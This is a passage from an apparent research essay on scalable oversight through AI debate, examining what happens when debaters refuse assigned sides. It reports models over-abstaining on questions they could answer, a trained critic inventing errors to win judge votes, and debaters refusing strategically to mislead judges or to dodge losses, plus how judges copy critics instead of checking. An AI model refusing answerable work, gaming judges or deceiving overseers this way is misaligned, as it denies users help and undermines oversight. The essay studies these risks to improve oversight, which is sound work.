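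*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that check clinical notes. It compared eight judge designs, each of which had to tell a flawed note from a clean version of the same note. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, when the flaw was added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when something had been left out. Even the best design scored only 0.53 when one of a fact's two mentions had been removed.

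An open refusal resembles a placeholder in that its words appear in the transcript, so a model judge should notice it much more easily than a missing quotation. The judge might still draw the wrong conclusion from the refusal, or none.

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) provides evidence on that second step. Five language models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, played a game modelled on job applications, insurance claims and used-car sales. A sender knew 12 or 24 facts, chose which to state, and could lie. The receiver could check a few of the claims and then had to estimate every fact, including those the sender had left out. The paper measures the receiver's "pessimism", meaning how far below average it estimated the omitted facts to be. A score of 0 means the receiver treated a missing fact as average.

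In the games with 12 facts, the five models scored between 0.03 and 0.10. In the larger games, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini scored within 0.02 of zero. They resembled the apple buyer who pays for 50 apples when the box has no label. But senders in this game paid for each claim they made, so they might have left out a fact because it was unfavourable or because it wasn't worth the cost of stating. Low pessimism may therefore have been reasonable.

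A more direct test would show a model judge a bare refusal, tell it how often the debater is right and how often the debater refuses, and ask for a probability. The test would then compare the judge's answer with the figure from Bayes' rule, which is 88% in the example.

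## Whether a revealed answer ruins the debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate so that a judge could find the right answer without having to trust either debater. If debaters may refuse, the judge could end up trusting one of them after all. The argument for this worry has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Debaters refuse to argue the sides they believe are false.
2. The judge notices when a debater refuses.
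3. The judge then rules against the debater that refused.
4. The other debater's arguments therefore make no difference, and the verdict rests on the word of the debater that refused.

Suppose a debater refuses to argue that 91 is prime and the judge immediately rules against it. The verdict is correct, but the judge would have ruled the same way if the opponent had written nonsense, or if the debater had mistakenly refused to argue for 97, which is prime.

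### How well the premises hold

Models' choices seem to follow their beliefs. When Carro and colleagues let models pick a side in 2025 without describing the judge to them, the models very rarely went against the views they had expressed earlier. The researchers did not explain the exceptions, and they called their method of measuring beliefs relatively weak. Refusing is harder than choosing a side because, unless the rules permit refusal, a debater has to disobey an instruction. An obedient model may not do that however strongly it disbelieves its side. Willingness to argue is therefore poor evidence that a model believes its side, even though refusal is good evidence that it doesn't.

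The judge will probably notice an open refusal, because it is harder to miss than evidence spread through a transcript. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, where transcripts ran up to 900 words, human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates, and in a quarter of those cases they had misread the debate or missed key evidence.

Whether the judge then rules against that debater depends on what else the judge knows. If two copies of a model are right 90% of the time and only one of them refuses, the side it refuses is almost 90% likely to be false, as calculated earlier. To rule for that side, the judge would need equally strong evidence that it is true, but the debater assigned to argue for it has written nothing.

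A judge can rule against the side a debater refuses to argue without relying on the refusal, by checking the debater's reasons if it gives any. The revealed answer ruins the debate only if the judge can't or doesn't check them. Both kinds of judge would usually rule against the refused side, so to tell them apart, experimenters would need to include cases in which a debater refuses to argue the true side.

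### If the judge has the right answer, what is missing?

One objection is that the judge wanted the truth and now has it. Losing the arguments may not matter much, either. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues forbade debaters to concede, so human judges had to rely on the arguments. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. They were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. A knowledgeable debater's refusals could easily have improved their accuracy more.

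Khan and colleagues answered this objection when they explained why researchers shouldn't tell a debater that its side is wrong. If the debater on the wrong side always gives up, the judge is 100% accurate. But the protocol is useless when there are no labels (known correct answers) and the model doesn't know the answer either. A debater can give up on exactly the wrong answers only if it knows which ones are wrong. In an experiment, it may know because the researchers told it, in which case its refusal only gives the judge the researchers' labels. Without labels, a refusal can reveal only what the model itself knows, and the model may not know the answer.

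In the remaining case, nobody has an answer key but the model knows the answer. A refusal is useful here, but a model honest enough to refuse every side it disbelieves would presumably also give the answer if asked directly, without a second debater. Debate is meant for models that might know the answer and not reveal it, and nobody can count on those models to refuse honestly.

A refusal also gives a judge little information when the judge has as much knowledge as the debater. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 both debate and judge questions from ten benchmarks, including MMLU. The judge did worse than GPT-4 answering alone on nine of the ten. Concessions were generally common on MMLU, but Khan and colleagues didn't report how many of these debates contained them. In any case, a concession from a copy of the judge could have given the judge little new information.

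A judge might learn something from the arguments that helps with other questions, which is less likely with a bare answer. Carro and colleagues tested this in 2026 by asking people about a related claim after the debate. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic aircraft might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

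The objection is sound for anyone who needs an answer now and has independent reasons to trust the model on that kind of question, and they should use the refusal. But the refusal causes trouble for researchers who want to measure how well debate works or use it to train models.

### How refusals inflate a judge's score

Suppose two debaters know the right answer to each of 1,000 questions. The one on the wrong side refuses 80% of the time and the one on the right side 2% of the time, independently of each other. If only one refuses, the judge rules against it. If both refuse, the judge guesses, and if both argue, the judge is right 60% of the time. The expected results are:

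| | Debates | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong side refuses | 784 | 784 |
| Only the right side refuses | 4 | 0 |
| Both refuse | 16 | 8 |
| Both argue | 196 | 118 |
| Total | 1,000 | 910 |

The judge's 91% accuracy is weaker evidence that debate works than it seems, because both sides argued in only 19.6% of the debates. In those, the judge did just 10 percentage points better than a coin toss.

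The judge's accuracy can rise even while the arguments get worse. Suppose new instructions make the debater on the wrong side refuse 90% of the time, and also muddle the remaining debates so badly that the judge can only guess. Accuracy would still rise to 94%.

These debaters always know the answer. If both held the same mistaken belief, the debater on the right side would refuse 80% of the time. With the original refusal rates, and a judge who is still right in 60% of the debates argued on both sides, accuracy on such questions would be 13%, compared with 60% without refusals. A benchmark of only questions that the debaters can answer would not show this drop.

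Researchers can report separately on the debates in which both sides were argued, but these aren't a random sample. Khan and colleagues found that debaters conceded less often when they could build a plausible case for the wrong answer. The remaining debates may therefore be the ones in which a judge is easiest to mislead, so the 60% could understate how well the judge would do if nobody refused.

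Refusals can't explain every good result. On the short stories, where concessions were rare, Khan and colleagues' human judges were right in 88% of debates, compared with 60% when they had no transcript.

### What a debater learns when its opponent refuses

Refusals can also deprive a model of feedback during training. One common method has a debater write several arguments on the same question. It then makes each argument more or less likely in future, depending on how its reward compares with the average:

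strength of the change = reward for this argument − average reward

Suppose the opponent has refused and the judge always rules against a debater that refuses. Every argument the other debater makes then earns a reward of 1, so the average reward is also 1 and the difference between the two is 0. A debater that argues 91 isn't prime by showing that 7 × 13 = 91 earns the same as one that writes "most numbers aren't prime", and training makes neither argument more likely.

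Other methods compare the reward with an average over many questions. If that average is 0.5, every argument against a refusing opponent scores 0.5 above it, so training makes the argument more likely whether it is good or bad. These changes add noise until they cancel out over many samples, which happens because the probabilities of all possible arguments must add up to 1.

In the example, the debater on the correct side argues in 980 of 1,000 debates, but its opponent refuses in 784 of those. It can learn about arguing only from the other 196, so it needs about five times as many debates as it would if nobody refused.

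Debaters arguing for the correct answer have a lot to learn. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that human judges got wrong. In 67% of them, the correct debater had used its evidence poorly, usually by choosing weak quotations. In 26%, it hadn't responded adequately to its opponent's arguments, and it can't practise that skill against an opponent that makes no arguments.

The loss is smaller if the judge still gives the arguments some weight. An argument that triples the odds that its side is right raises an undecided judge's confidence from 50% to 75%. If a refusal has already made the judge 95% sure of that side, the same argument raises the judge's confidence only to 98%. A debater rewarded according to the judge's confidence would therefore gain 25 points in the first case and 3 in the second. Refusals may also become rarer during training if they always lose, though this depends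 on how the rules score a refusal.

### Critics that were free to agree

The proposer-critic debates run by Elasky and colleagues offer some evidence on how judges respond when a debater reveals its opinion. When the critic agreed with the proposer, the judge learned much the same thing as when a debater refuses to oppose an answer, although the critic had no assigned side to refuse.

The critic opened the debate over the proposer's solution, then both debaters made two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks with hidden tests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The judge could see the whole problem and the solution, so it could try to check everything itself, unlike the judges of the short-story debates. For comparison, it also judged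 the solutions in consultancy, with no critic.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. Each F1 score is 2PR / (P + R). For incorrect solutions, P is the share of the judge's rejections that are justified, and R is the share of incorrect solutions that the judge rejects. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

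They tested five pairs of models. The table gives the gain in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in hundredths ("points"). The other columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some of its own checking, such as tracing the code or testing the rule against the examples.

| Debater / judge | Gain | Checked: solution only | Checked: consultancy | Checked: solution and critic's opening | Checked: full debate |
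|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +14.0 | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B (code) | +1.4 | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The three large gains are statistically significant. The other two results are consistent with no effect, though the experiment could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points. Simpler instructions for the judge cut the larger Qwen pair's gain to 7.3 points, mainly because the judge then did better in consultancy. Where debate helped, it did so mostly by keeping judges from accepting wrong solutions. The Gemini judge wrongly accepted 18.3% of all solutions in consultancy and 8.3% in debate.

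The later speeches made no measurable difference. On the three pairs that gained, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether judges saw the full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening.

In an earlier experiment, from February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako also let debaters choose their positions, and found that arguments could fail to help a judge, or even do harm, when nobody refused. In most conditions, judges who saw only the proposed solutions were at least as accurate as judges who also read a debate. When two GPT-5-mini debaters both gave wrong solutions to a programming task, the judge was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that the judge saw two confident opponents and concluded that one of them must be right. In the later 2026 paper, Elasky and colleagues instead attribute the problem to faulty tests and ambiguous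 task descriptions.

### Did the judges check the critic or copy it?

The judges in the five-pair experiment may simply have adopted the critic's opinion. On the three pairs that gained, the judge's macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen model raised the judge's score from 0.66 to 0.80 when it saw only the solutions, but the score stayed at 0.85 when it also saw the critic's opening. That would be expected if the critic's ability limited the judge's score. However, the new judge was the same model as the critic, so the two may have made the same mistakes.

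The checking rates, however, suggest that the gpt-oss judge relied on the debaters' word in debate, as the argument about refusals predicts. It checked the solution in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but only 31% in debate. The judges that gained from debate checked in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after a full debate. The drop in checking did not show in the gpt-oss judge's macro-F1, which hardly changed because its critic was no better at classifying solutions than the judge was alone.

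Two of the published transcripts show judges overruling a critic. In one, a program had to build a tree, a branching structure of n connected points, whose branch sizes added up to a given total s. The program accepted some totals too small for any tree. The critic declared the program correct in its opening speech. While preparing its next speech, it worked out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1 and realised that the program could fail. It kept defending the program because it was instructed not to change its position. The judge then tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that the program built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the solution.

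The paper's summary of this debate credits the critic with supplying the minimum but doesn't mention that the critic had endorsed the program. The proposer's reply discussed the critic's private doubts. The critic's reasoning had apparently leaked into the debate, and the judge may have read it too.

In the other transcript, the critic noticed that the proposer's puzzle grid contained a second copy of the input, but decided this might be allowed and agreed with the solution. The judge reconsidered the objection the critic had dropped, found that no example contained its input twice, and rejected the grid, which was wrong in 165 of its 400 cells. A judge that copied the critic's stance would have been wrong in both debates.

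Such successes can't have raised the overall scores much. The Gemini critic was wrong on 9.1% of the puzzles, and the judge that read its opening was wrong on 9.2%. Either the judge seldom overruled the critic, or when it did, it was wrong about as often as it was right.

The checking rates also need some caution because Claude Opus assigned the labels and no human verified a sample of them. The rates also cover only correct verdicts, and the checking wasn't always independent. In at least 89% of the cases where a judge accepted a wrong puzzle solution, the judge had adopted the proposer's rule and tested the grid against it.

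The experiment also doesn't show how a stance without reasons would affect judges. In the two transcripts described above, the critic opened with a long series of tests and reasons, but in one from the gpt-oss pair, it opened with only the word "DISAGREE". Researchers could separate the effect of the stance from that of the reasons by giving some judges only the stance and others only the reasons. For now, the results suggest that the critic's ability limits how much a judge can gain, and that judges gain when they check what the critic tells them. This favours a refusal with reasons the judge can check over a refusal without reasons.

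Elasky and colleagues measured how accurately judges labelled solutions, but didn't train any debaters. They point out that speeches with no effect on the verdict might still be useful in training, for instance by giving the model more varied arguments to learn from. The critics' instructions described when they would win or lose, but the critics weren't trained on the results. A critic trained on verdicts that follow its stance could learn to take whichever stance earns the most reward.

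## Refusing in order not to lose

When a debater refuses because it disbelieves its side, the refusal gives the judge evidence about the answer. But a debater rewarded for winning may refuse only because it expects to lose, and the two kinds of refusal can look identical.

### When refusing pays

Suppose a win pays 1, a loss pays 0 and declining pays c. A debater with a chance p of winning earns, on average,

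p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

by arguing. If it cares only about reward, it refuses whenever p is below c. The truth of its side affects this choice only by making the side easier or harder to defend.

Suppose a consultant is assigned an answer to the question of whether a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. The true answer is yes, with a chance of about 51%, but many people find that hard to believe and the proof takes some arithmetic. Suppose also that the judge would accept the true answer 35% of the time and the false answer 70% of the time. (These can total more than 100% because they come from separate consultancies.) With c = 0.5, a consultant assigned the true answer refuses, since 0.35 is less than 0.5, while one assigned the false answer argues, since 0.7 is greater than 0.5.

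A judge who rejects every refused side and accepts every other side is now always wrong about this question. The same judge would have been right about a third of the time by listening to the arguments.

Suppose a fifth of all questions are like this one, and that on the rest the judge accepts true answers 70% of the time and false answers 30% of the time. The consultant refuses to argue the false side of the ordinary questions and the true side of the misleading ones. A judge who treats the refused side as false is therefore right 80% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a judge who listens to the arguments. The refusals remove the judge's random errors because the consultant predicts which answer the judge would usually accept, but they also make the judge wrong every time on questions the judge would usually get wrong.

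These results depend on a rule that rewards declining. Without such a rule, the judge still has to decide the debate after a refusal, and sides with the refuser with probability c. If judges treat refusals as confessions, c is close to 0, and a debater can't protect its reward by refusing unless arguing itself reduces the reward. For instance, a debater that expects to lose 0.1 in length penalties does better to refuse whenever p, its chance of winning by arguing, is below c + 0.1.

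### Two debaters who know the odds

The first debater wins with probability p and its opponent with probability 1 − p. If one debater refuses, it receives c and the other receives 1 − c, so the rewards still add up to 1. The first debater refuses when p is below c. Its opponent refuses when 1 − p is below c, that is, when p is above 1 − c. If both know p, the debate goes ahead only when p lies between c and 1 − c.

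| Payoff for declining (c) | Debates that go ahead | Share of debates, if every p is equally common |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 100% |
| 0.2 | p from 0.2 to 0.8 | 60% |
| 0.4 | p from 0.4 to 0.6 | 20% |
| 0.5 | Exact ties | 0% |

When c, the reward for refusing, is 0, refusing never beats arguing. At c = 0.2, a debater does better by refusing whenever its chance of winning is below 20%, so the most lopsided debates don't take place. A debater with a 10% chance of winning, for example, doubles its expected reward by refusing, from 0.1 to 0.2, while its opponent's falls from 0.9 to 0.8. At c = 0.5, the score many games give for a draw, the weaker side always refuses. Above 0.5, refusing earns a higher expected reward than arguing an even debate, so two well-matched debaters would each want to refuse first.

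Whatever a debater gains by refusing, its opponent loses. The debater with the more persuasive case therefore benefits if the debate goes ahead, even if its answer is false. The judge hears only the closest debates and will often decide them wrongly, no matter how well it would have judged the others.

### Debaters who misjudge their chances

A debater that is unsure of p can still maximise its average reward by comparing its average estimate of p with c, but it may gain by waiting to learn more before it decides. Suppose c is 0.3 and the debater's chance of winning is either 0.1 or 0.7, equally likely, depending on whether its opponent has found a decisive argument. The average is 0.4, so a debater that has to choose at the start argues and earns 0.4 on average. If it can read its opponent's opening first, it refuses when its chance is 0.1 and argues when it is 0.7, which earns (0.3 + 0.7)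 / 2 = 0.5 on average. A refusal at that point mainly reveals that the opponent opened well.

A mistaken estimate has a larger effect. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on policy questions between ten models available in early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each speech, the models privately estimated their chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 73% after the openings to 83% by the end, although accurate estimates from the two sides should add up to about 100%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances above 75%, so neither would have refused even at c = 0.5.

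A panel of AI judges favoured the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time. The judges often disagreed with one another, but if that figure is roughly right, the side proposing the motion should usually have refused at c = 0.5. Models that overestimate their chances of winning in this way would refuse less often than the payoffs predict. But the models were not rewarded for accurate estimates, and training on real verdicts might correct them. When a model's private reasoning contained a number, its stated estimate differed from that number in 9% to 20% of cases, depending on the experiment.

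Trained debaters may also fail to choose the strategy with the highest payoff. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models in a version of debate where one model breaks a claim into parts and another estimates the probability that each part is true. The rewards followed a theory under which honest play should win, but the models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimates or settled into uninformative play. The thresholds derived above also predict how skilled debaters would behave, so trained models may not follow them.

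### How a critic stopped conceding

No published experiment appears to have given debaters a fixed reward for refusing an assigned side. The closest evidence from debate training is a 2026 mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice, who solved the problems, and Bob, her critic, and it learned from both roles. The weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The debaters' model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

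Bob's reward was 1 − r, the share of votes against Alice. But his default prompt called him an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions, and it described misleading the judge as a failure of his role. Under an alternative prompt, he was to present the strongest evidence against Alice. If he found no error, he was to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking, without suggesting that the solution was correct.

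Early in training, Bob often conceded. Late in training he rarely did, and he behaved the same way under both prompts. He either pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether its numbers had to be real or could be complex. Such complaints occasionally won him some votes but rarely a majority. In one late debate, Alice correctly solved a problem about logarithms. Bob claimed she was wrong because she had used a formula inconsistently, but the judge worked through the algebra and rejected his objection.

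Bob would object anyway because a quibble that wins even one of the judge's eight votes earns him 0.125. The experiment had no formal move for conceding, so Bob could concede only in his argument. The judge still voted, and Bob's reward still depended on the votes. A convincing concession therefore earned him close to 0, and when declining earns 0, it never beats arguing.

Bob stopped conceding even though Alice's accuracy rose to about 75%, which would have given an honest critic more correct solutions to confirm. He also seems to have been able to recognise them. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for labelling solutions correctly according to an answer key, and he learned to do it reasonably well. In another, they told Alice to give wrong answers, but she learned to give correct ones because they were an easier way to win. Training on the reward therefore overrode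 instructions to deceive as well as instructions to be honest.

Kenton and colleagues also allowed draws in preliminary runs. These runs did no better than training Alice without a critic, and some may have done worse. Runs with critics that weren't trained alongside Alice had similar results, and the team concluded from both that Bob has to learn along with her. They didn't report how they scored a draw or how often the players agreed to one, so we can't tell from these runs whether Bob used draws to avoid losing.

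### Paying models to say "I don't know"

Researchers have studied rewards for declining more closely in ordinary question answering, where a model can abstain by saying that it doesn't know. The arithmetic is the same as for refusal in a debate, but the situations differ in three ways. An abstaining model doubts the best answer it can find, whereas a debater refuses to defend an answer that someone else chose, and may be certain which answer is true. The abstaining model's reward depends on an answer key, so p is the chance of being right, not of persuading a judge. Abstaining also leaves the question open, whereas after a refusal only the opponent's answer has a defender.

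Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* how scoring sets the confidence threshold for answering. Under right-or-wrong marking, which nine of the ten benchmarks they list use, abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is always at least as good. They propose choosing a confidence level t, stating it in the question, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a mistake. With t = 0.9, a right answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 9 and abstaining earns 0, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only above 90% confidence. If the scores are rescaled so that a mistake earns 0 and a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns t, so t is the same quantity as c.

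The same conversion lets us compare other experiments. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical entrance exam questions, with "I don't know" as an extra option. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and the reward for abstaining varied from −0.5 to 0.3, which corresponds to c from 0.25 to 0.65.

| c | Granite 2B abstains | Granite 2B is right | Qwen 4B abstains | Qwen 4B is right |
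|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% |
| 0.375 | 7% | 46.4% | 6.5% | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 15% | 16% | 55.7% |
| 0.65 | 100% | 0% | 41% | 48% |

The weaker model came to abstain on every question, which may have been more than its reward justified. At c = 0.5, it still answered about a fifth of the questions and got 71% of those right. At that accuracy, answering the same questions would still have been worthwhile at c = 0.65, but the model trained with that payoff answered none. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the 71% is based on about 21 answers.

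On open-ended mathematics problems, reward alone didn't teach the Granite model to abstain. Before training, it said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of the problems, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. After a preliminary stage that taught it to abstain by example, it abstained on 44% of the problems at c = 0.25 and 96% at c = 0.5. Similarly, a debater that never refuses might never learn that refusing would increase its reward. If honesty training already makes a debater refuse occasionally, the reward can reinforce those refusals.

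Rewarding abstention doesn't always make a model abstain too often. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers, equivalent to c = 0.5. On one benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with access to retrieved documents cut its wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, while its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. During training, the model abstained more on questions where all its other attempts were wrong and less where at least one was right.

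*TIAR* (2026) objects that these rewards fix the threshold at 0.5 however hard the questions are. It proposes a reward of 1 − 2p for abstaining, where p is the model's success rate on a question. Attempting the question earns 2p − 1 on average, so the two options still break even at p = 0.5, but training pushes the model towards the better one more strongly. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) keeps the abstention reward fixed and uses it to control how often the model abstains. The model can abstain at any point in its reasoning, much as a debater might refuse after reading its opponent's opening.

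### Declining questions the model could answer

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case of a model abstaining too much. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on trivia questions. They penalized mistakes and gave no points or penalty for abstaining. The first word of each response committed the model to answering or declining. They chose the mix of easy and hard questions so that answering every question would lose points on average.

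Che and colleagues then tested the model on 500 easy questions kept out of training. When forced to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time. Within ten training steps, its median probability of choosing to answer these questions fell from 100% to less than 1% in all three runs. In matched runs where they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. The penalties for wrong answers had taught the model to decline questions it could answer correctly.

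Meanwhile, the average reward rose towards 0, because a model that declines everything avoids any loss. Someone looking only at a chart of the reward would therefore mistake the collapse for progress.

Recovery was difficult because a model that declines gets no practice at answering. If P is the probability of answering, the training pressure on that choice is proportional to P(1 − P). This factor is 0.25 when P is one half, but by the end of the runs P had fallen to 0.00002 or less, making the factor at least 12,000 times smaller. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying from the original model, which should have pulled P back up, but the same factor weakens that pull too. A larger model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps. It recovered on most of the easy questions after about 6,000 steps, though Che and colleagues ran this test only once.

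Their remedy was to make the model answer every question in training and report its confidence separately, so that developers could withhold low-confidence answers once the model was in use. They suggest that Wei and colleagues avoided the collapse because their training questions were probably easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than refusing. Their own experiments don't cover free-text refusals, the form a debater's refusal would usually take.

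Che and colleagues also found that training can act on a different payoff from the one in the rules. GRPO, a widely used method that compares several attempts at the same question, adjusts each reward for the group's average and spread. Once a model has nearly stopped answering, a group usually contains at most one answer, and the adjustment gives a wrong answer the same weight as a right one, however large the written penalty. A penalty of 4.5, which should set the threshold at 0.82, then acts like a penalty of 1, which sets it at 0.5.

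A debater could miss out on practice in the same way. Suppose it has a 35% chance of winning with a true but difficult answer, and a few thousand debates would teach it to explain the answer well enough to win 60% of the time. At c = 0.5, it would eventually do better by arguing than by refusing. But training typically rewards only the result of each debate, not what the debater learns from losing, so the debater refuses from the start and never improves. It therefore gets no practice at arguing for the truths that a judge is least likely to accept without a good explanation.

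Whether a debater would also refuse winnable debates depends on its average chance of winning. When copies of one model argue both sides, that average is 0.5, so arguing everything beats refusing everything as long as c, the reward for refusing, is below 0.5. A critic's average may be lower. With Alice right about 75% of the time, an accurate judge would give Bob an average of only 0.25, so he would do better to decline everything than to criticise everything if declining earned him more than that. If a draw was worth half a point in the preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, Bob had a strong reason to seek one, which might explain why those runs were no better than training without a critic.

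### Refusing in order to mislead

A debater might also refuse in order to influence what the judge believes. For example, a model may be assigned to argue that 91 is not prime when its goal is to convince the judge that it is. If the model writes that 7 × 13 = 91, the judge can check the multiplication and see that 91 is not prime. But if it refuses, saying it "cannot honestly support" the claim, a judge who takes a refusal as a sign that the assigned side is false will conclude that 91 is prime.

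Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver can't verify it. Crawford and Sobel, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), studied a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. The more closely their interests agree, the more the message can convey. In the paper's best-known example, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender wants the receiver's estimate to be higher than the truth by an amount b. If b is 0.1, the sender can credibly report only whether the number is above or below 0.3. If the receiver believed finer reports, the sender would exaggerate, so the receiver doesn't believe them. If b is 0.25 or more, the receiver learns nothing from the message.

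A debater rewarded only for winning has interests even further from the judge's, because it wants the judge to accept its side whether or not it is true. If some way of refusing made the judge more favourable, debaters with true and false sides would both use it, and the judge would have no reason to believe either. Refusals can still carry information when the debater gives something up by refusing. A debater that refuses trades its chance p of winning for c, so it gives up more when its side is easier to defend. Refusals therefore help the judge identify the true side only where true sides already tend to win.

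The judge may also face a mix of honest and deceptive debaters. Suppose all of them know the answer and a coin toss assigns their sides. A share h are honest, so they refuse every false side and defend every true one. The others want the judge to be wrong, so they do the opposite. A refused side is then false with probability h. At h = 0.8, the judge should treat a refused side as false, although a fifth of refusals are deceptive. At h = 0.5, a refused side is equally likely to be true or false, so the judge learns nothing from the refusal.

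If h falls below 0.5, the judge could start treating refusals as evidence for the refused side, but the misleading debaters would adapt. At h = 0.4, they could refuse two-thirds of their true sides and defend the rest. Deceptive refusals would then be as common as honest ones (0.6 × ⅔ = 0.4), and the judge could do no better than ignore refusals. A judge also can't easily measure h, because a misleading debater might refuse honestly on any question that looks like a test.

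A debater that also earns reward loses p − c through this deception. With the true answer about birthdays, where p is 0.35, a misleading refusal loses the debater 0.25 if c is 0.1 and nothing if c is 0.35. Rewarding debaters for declining therefore reduces what they lose by deceiving, and that loss is already smallest for truths that are hard to defend.

No published experiment appears to show a debater refusing to argue a true side in order to mislead. The judges studied by Elasky and colleagues would have been vulnerable to a similar tactic, since most of their gain came from the critic's opening, but those critics were not told to deceive.

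Kenton and colleagues did give such an instruction in one experiment with a weakened judge, telling Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to persuade the judge that wrong solutions were right and right ones wrong. Early in training, Bob sometimes conceded to plainly flawed mathematics, as his instructions required. He also often missed blatant errors, so some of these concessions may have been carelessness. Later in training, he frequently invented errors in Alice's work, which a reward of 1 − r encourages regardless of the prompt.

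## Forbidding refusal, or telling the judge to ignore it

The simplest way to keep a refusal from revealing the answer is to forbid debaters to refuse. Researchers could also allow refusals and tell the judge to ignore them. Both rules have precedents in law. English barristers may not turn down a client because they believe the client is guilty, and American jurors may not treat a defendant's silence as evidence of guilt.

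### When a refusal counts as a loss

If researchers score a refusal as a loss, the payoff for declining, c, is 0, and a debater that cares only about reward never gains by refusing. Every answer then has a defender, so the judge hears lopsided debates as well as close ones, and the debater on the correct side can practise against an opponent that responds.

Under the rule, if one debater still refuses, it loses and its opponent wins, just as if the judge had treated the refusal as a confession. In the earlier example of 1,000 debates between knowledgeable debaters, exactly one side refuses in 788. The rule would settle all of those without anyone reading an argument, and if researchers counted the results as verdicts, their judge would again seem to be right 91% of the time. To avoid this, researchers can apply the loss only to the refuser's reward and leave the debate out when measuring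 the judge's accuracy and training the opponent.

A penalty also deters only debaters that have trained on it. Most experiments use existing models, and a model that refuses because of its honesty training may still refuse when told it will lose for doing so. Training can change this, as it did for the critic that stopped conceding in the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues. But a debater that can no longer refuse may argue vaguely or badly instead, and researchers can't easily penalize that because it looks like a lack of skill.

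Forbidding refusals also deprives the judge of any information those refusals would have revealed. In the earlier consultancy example, the accuracy of a judge who relied only on refusals would drop from 81% to 50%.

### Is it a lie to argue an assigned side?

A developer might hesitate to forbid refusals if that means ordering a model to lie. A debater that calls 91 prime is trying to convince the judge of something the debater believes is false, which is close to the ordinary meaning of lying. Unlike someone hearing an ordinary lie, though, the judge knows that a coin toss chose the debater's side.

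Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses this difference to decide when its honesty norms apply. The norms cover only sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true. They don't cover performative assertions, which both speakers know don't directly express the speaker's own views. If a user asks for counterarguments or a persuasive essay, Claude isn't lying even when it disagrees with what it writes. Anthropic defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening.

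Under these definitions, a debater can argue that 91 is prime without lying, provided the judge knows that the debater was assigned its side. The same argument would be deceptive in a consultancy if the judge thought the consultant had chosen its answer. The judge's consent probably has limits. Someone judging a debate about a short story expects one side to be wrong but may assume that the quotations are genuine, so an invented quotation could deceive even a judge who understood the rules.

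Anthropic also lets Claude add a caveat when an essay doesn't reflect its views. If a debater adds "these aren't my own views" only when it disbelieves its side, the judge learns as much from the caveat as from a refusal, so a ban on refusals would have to cover caveats too.

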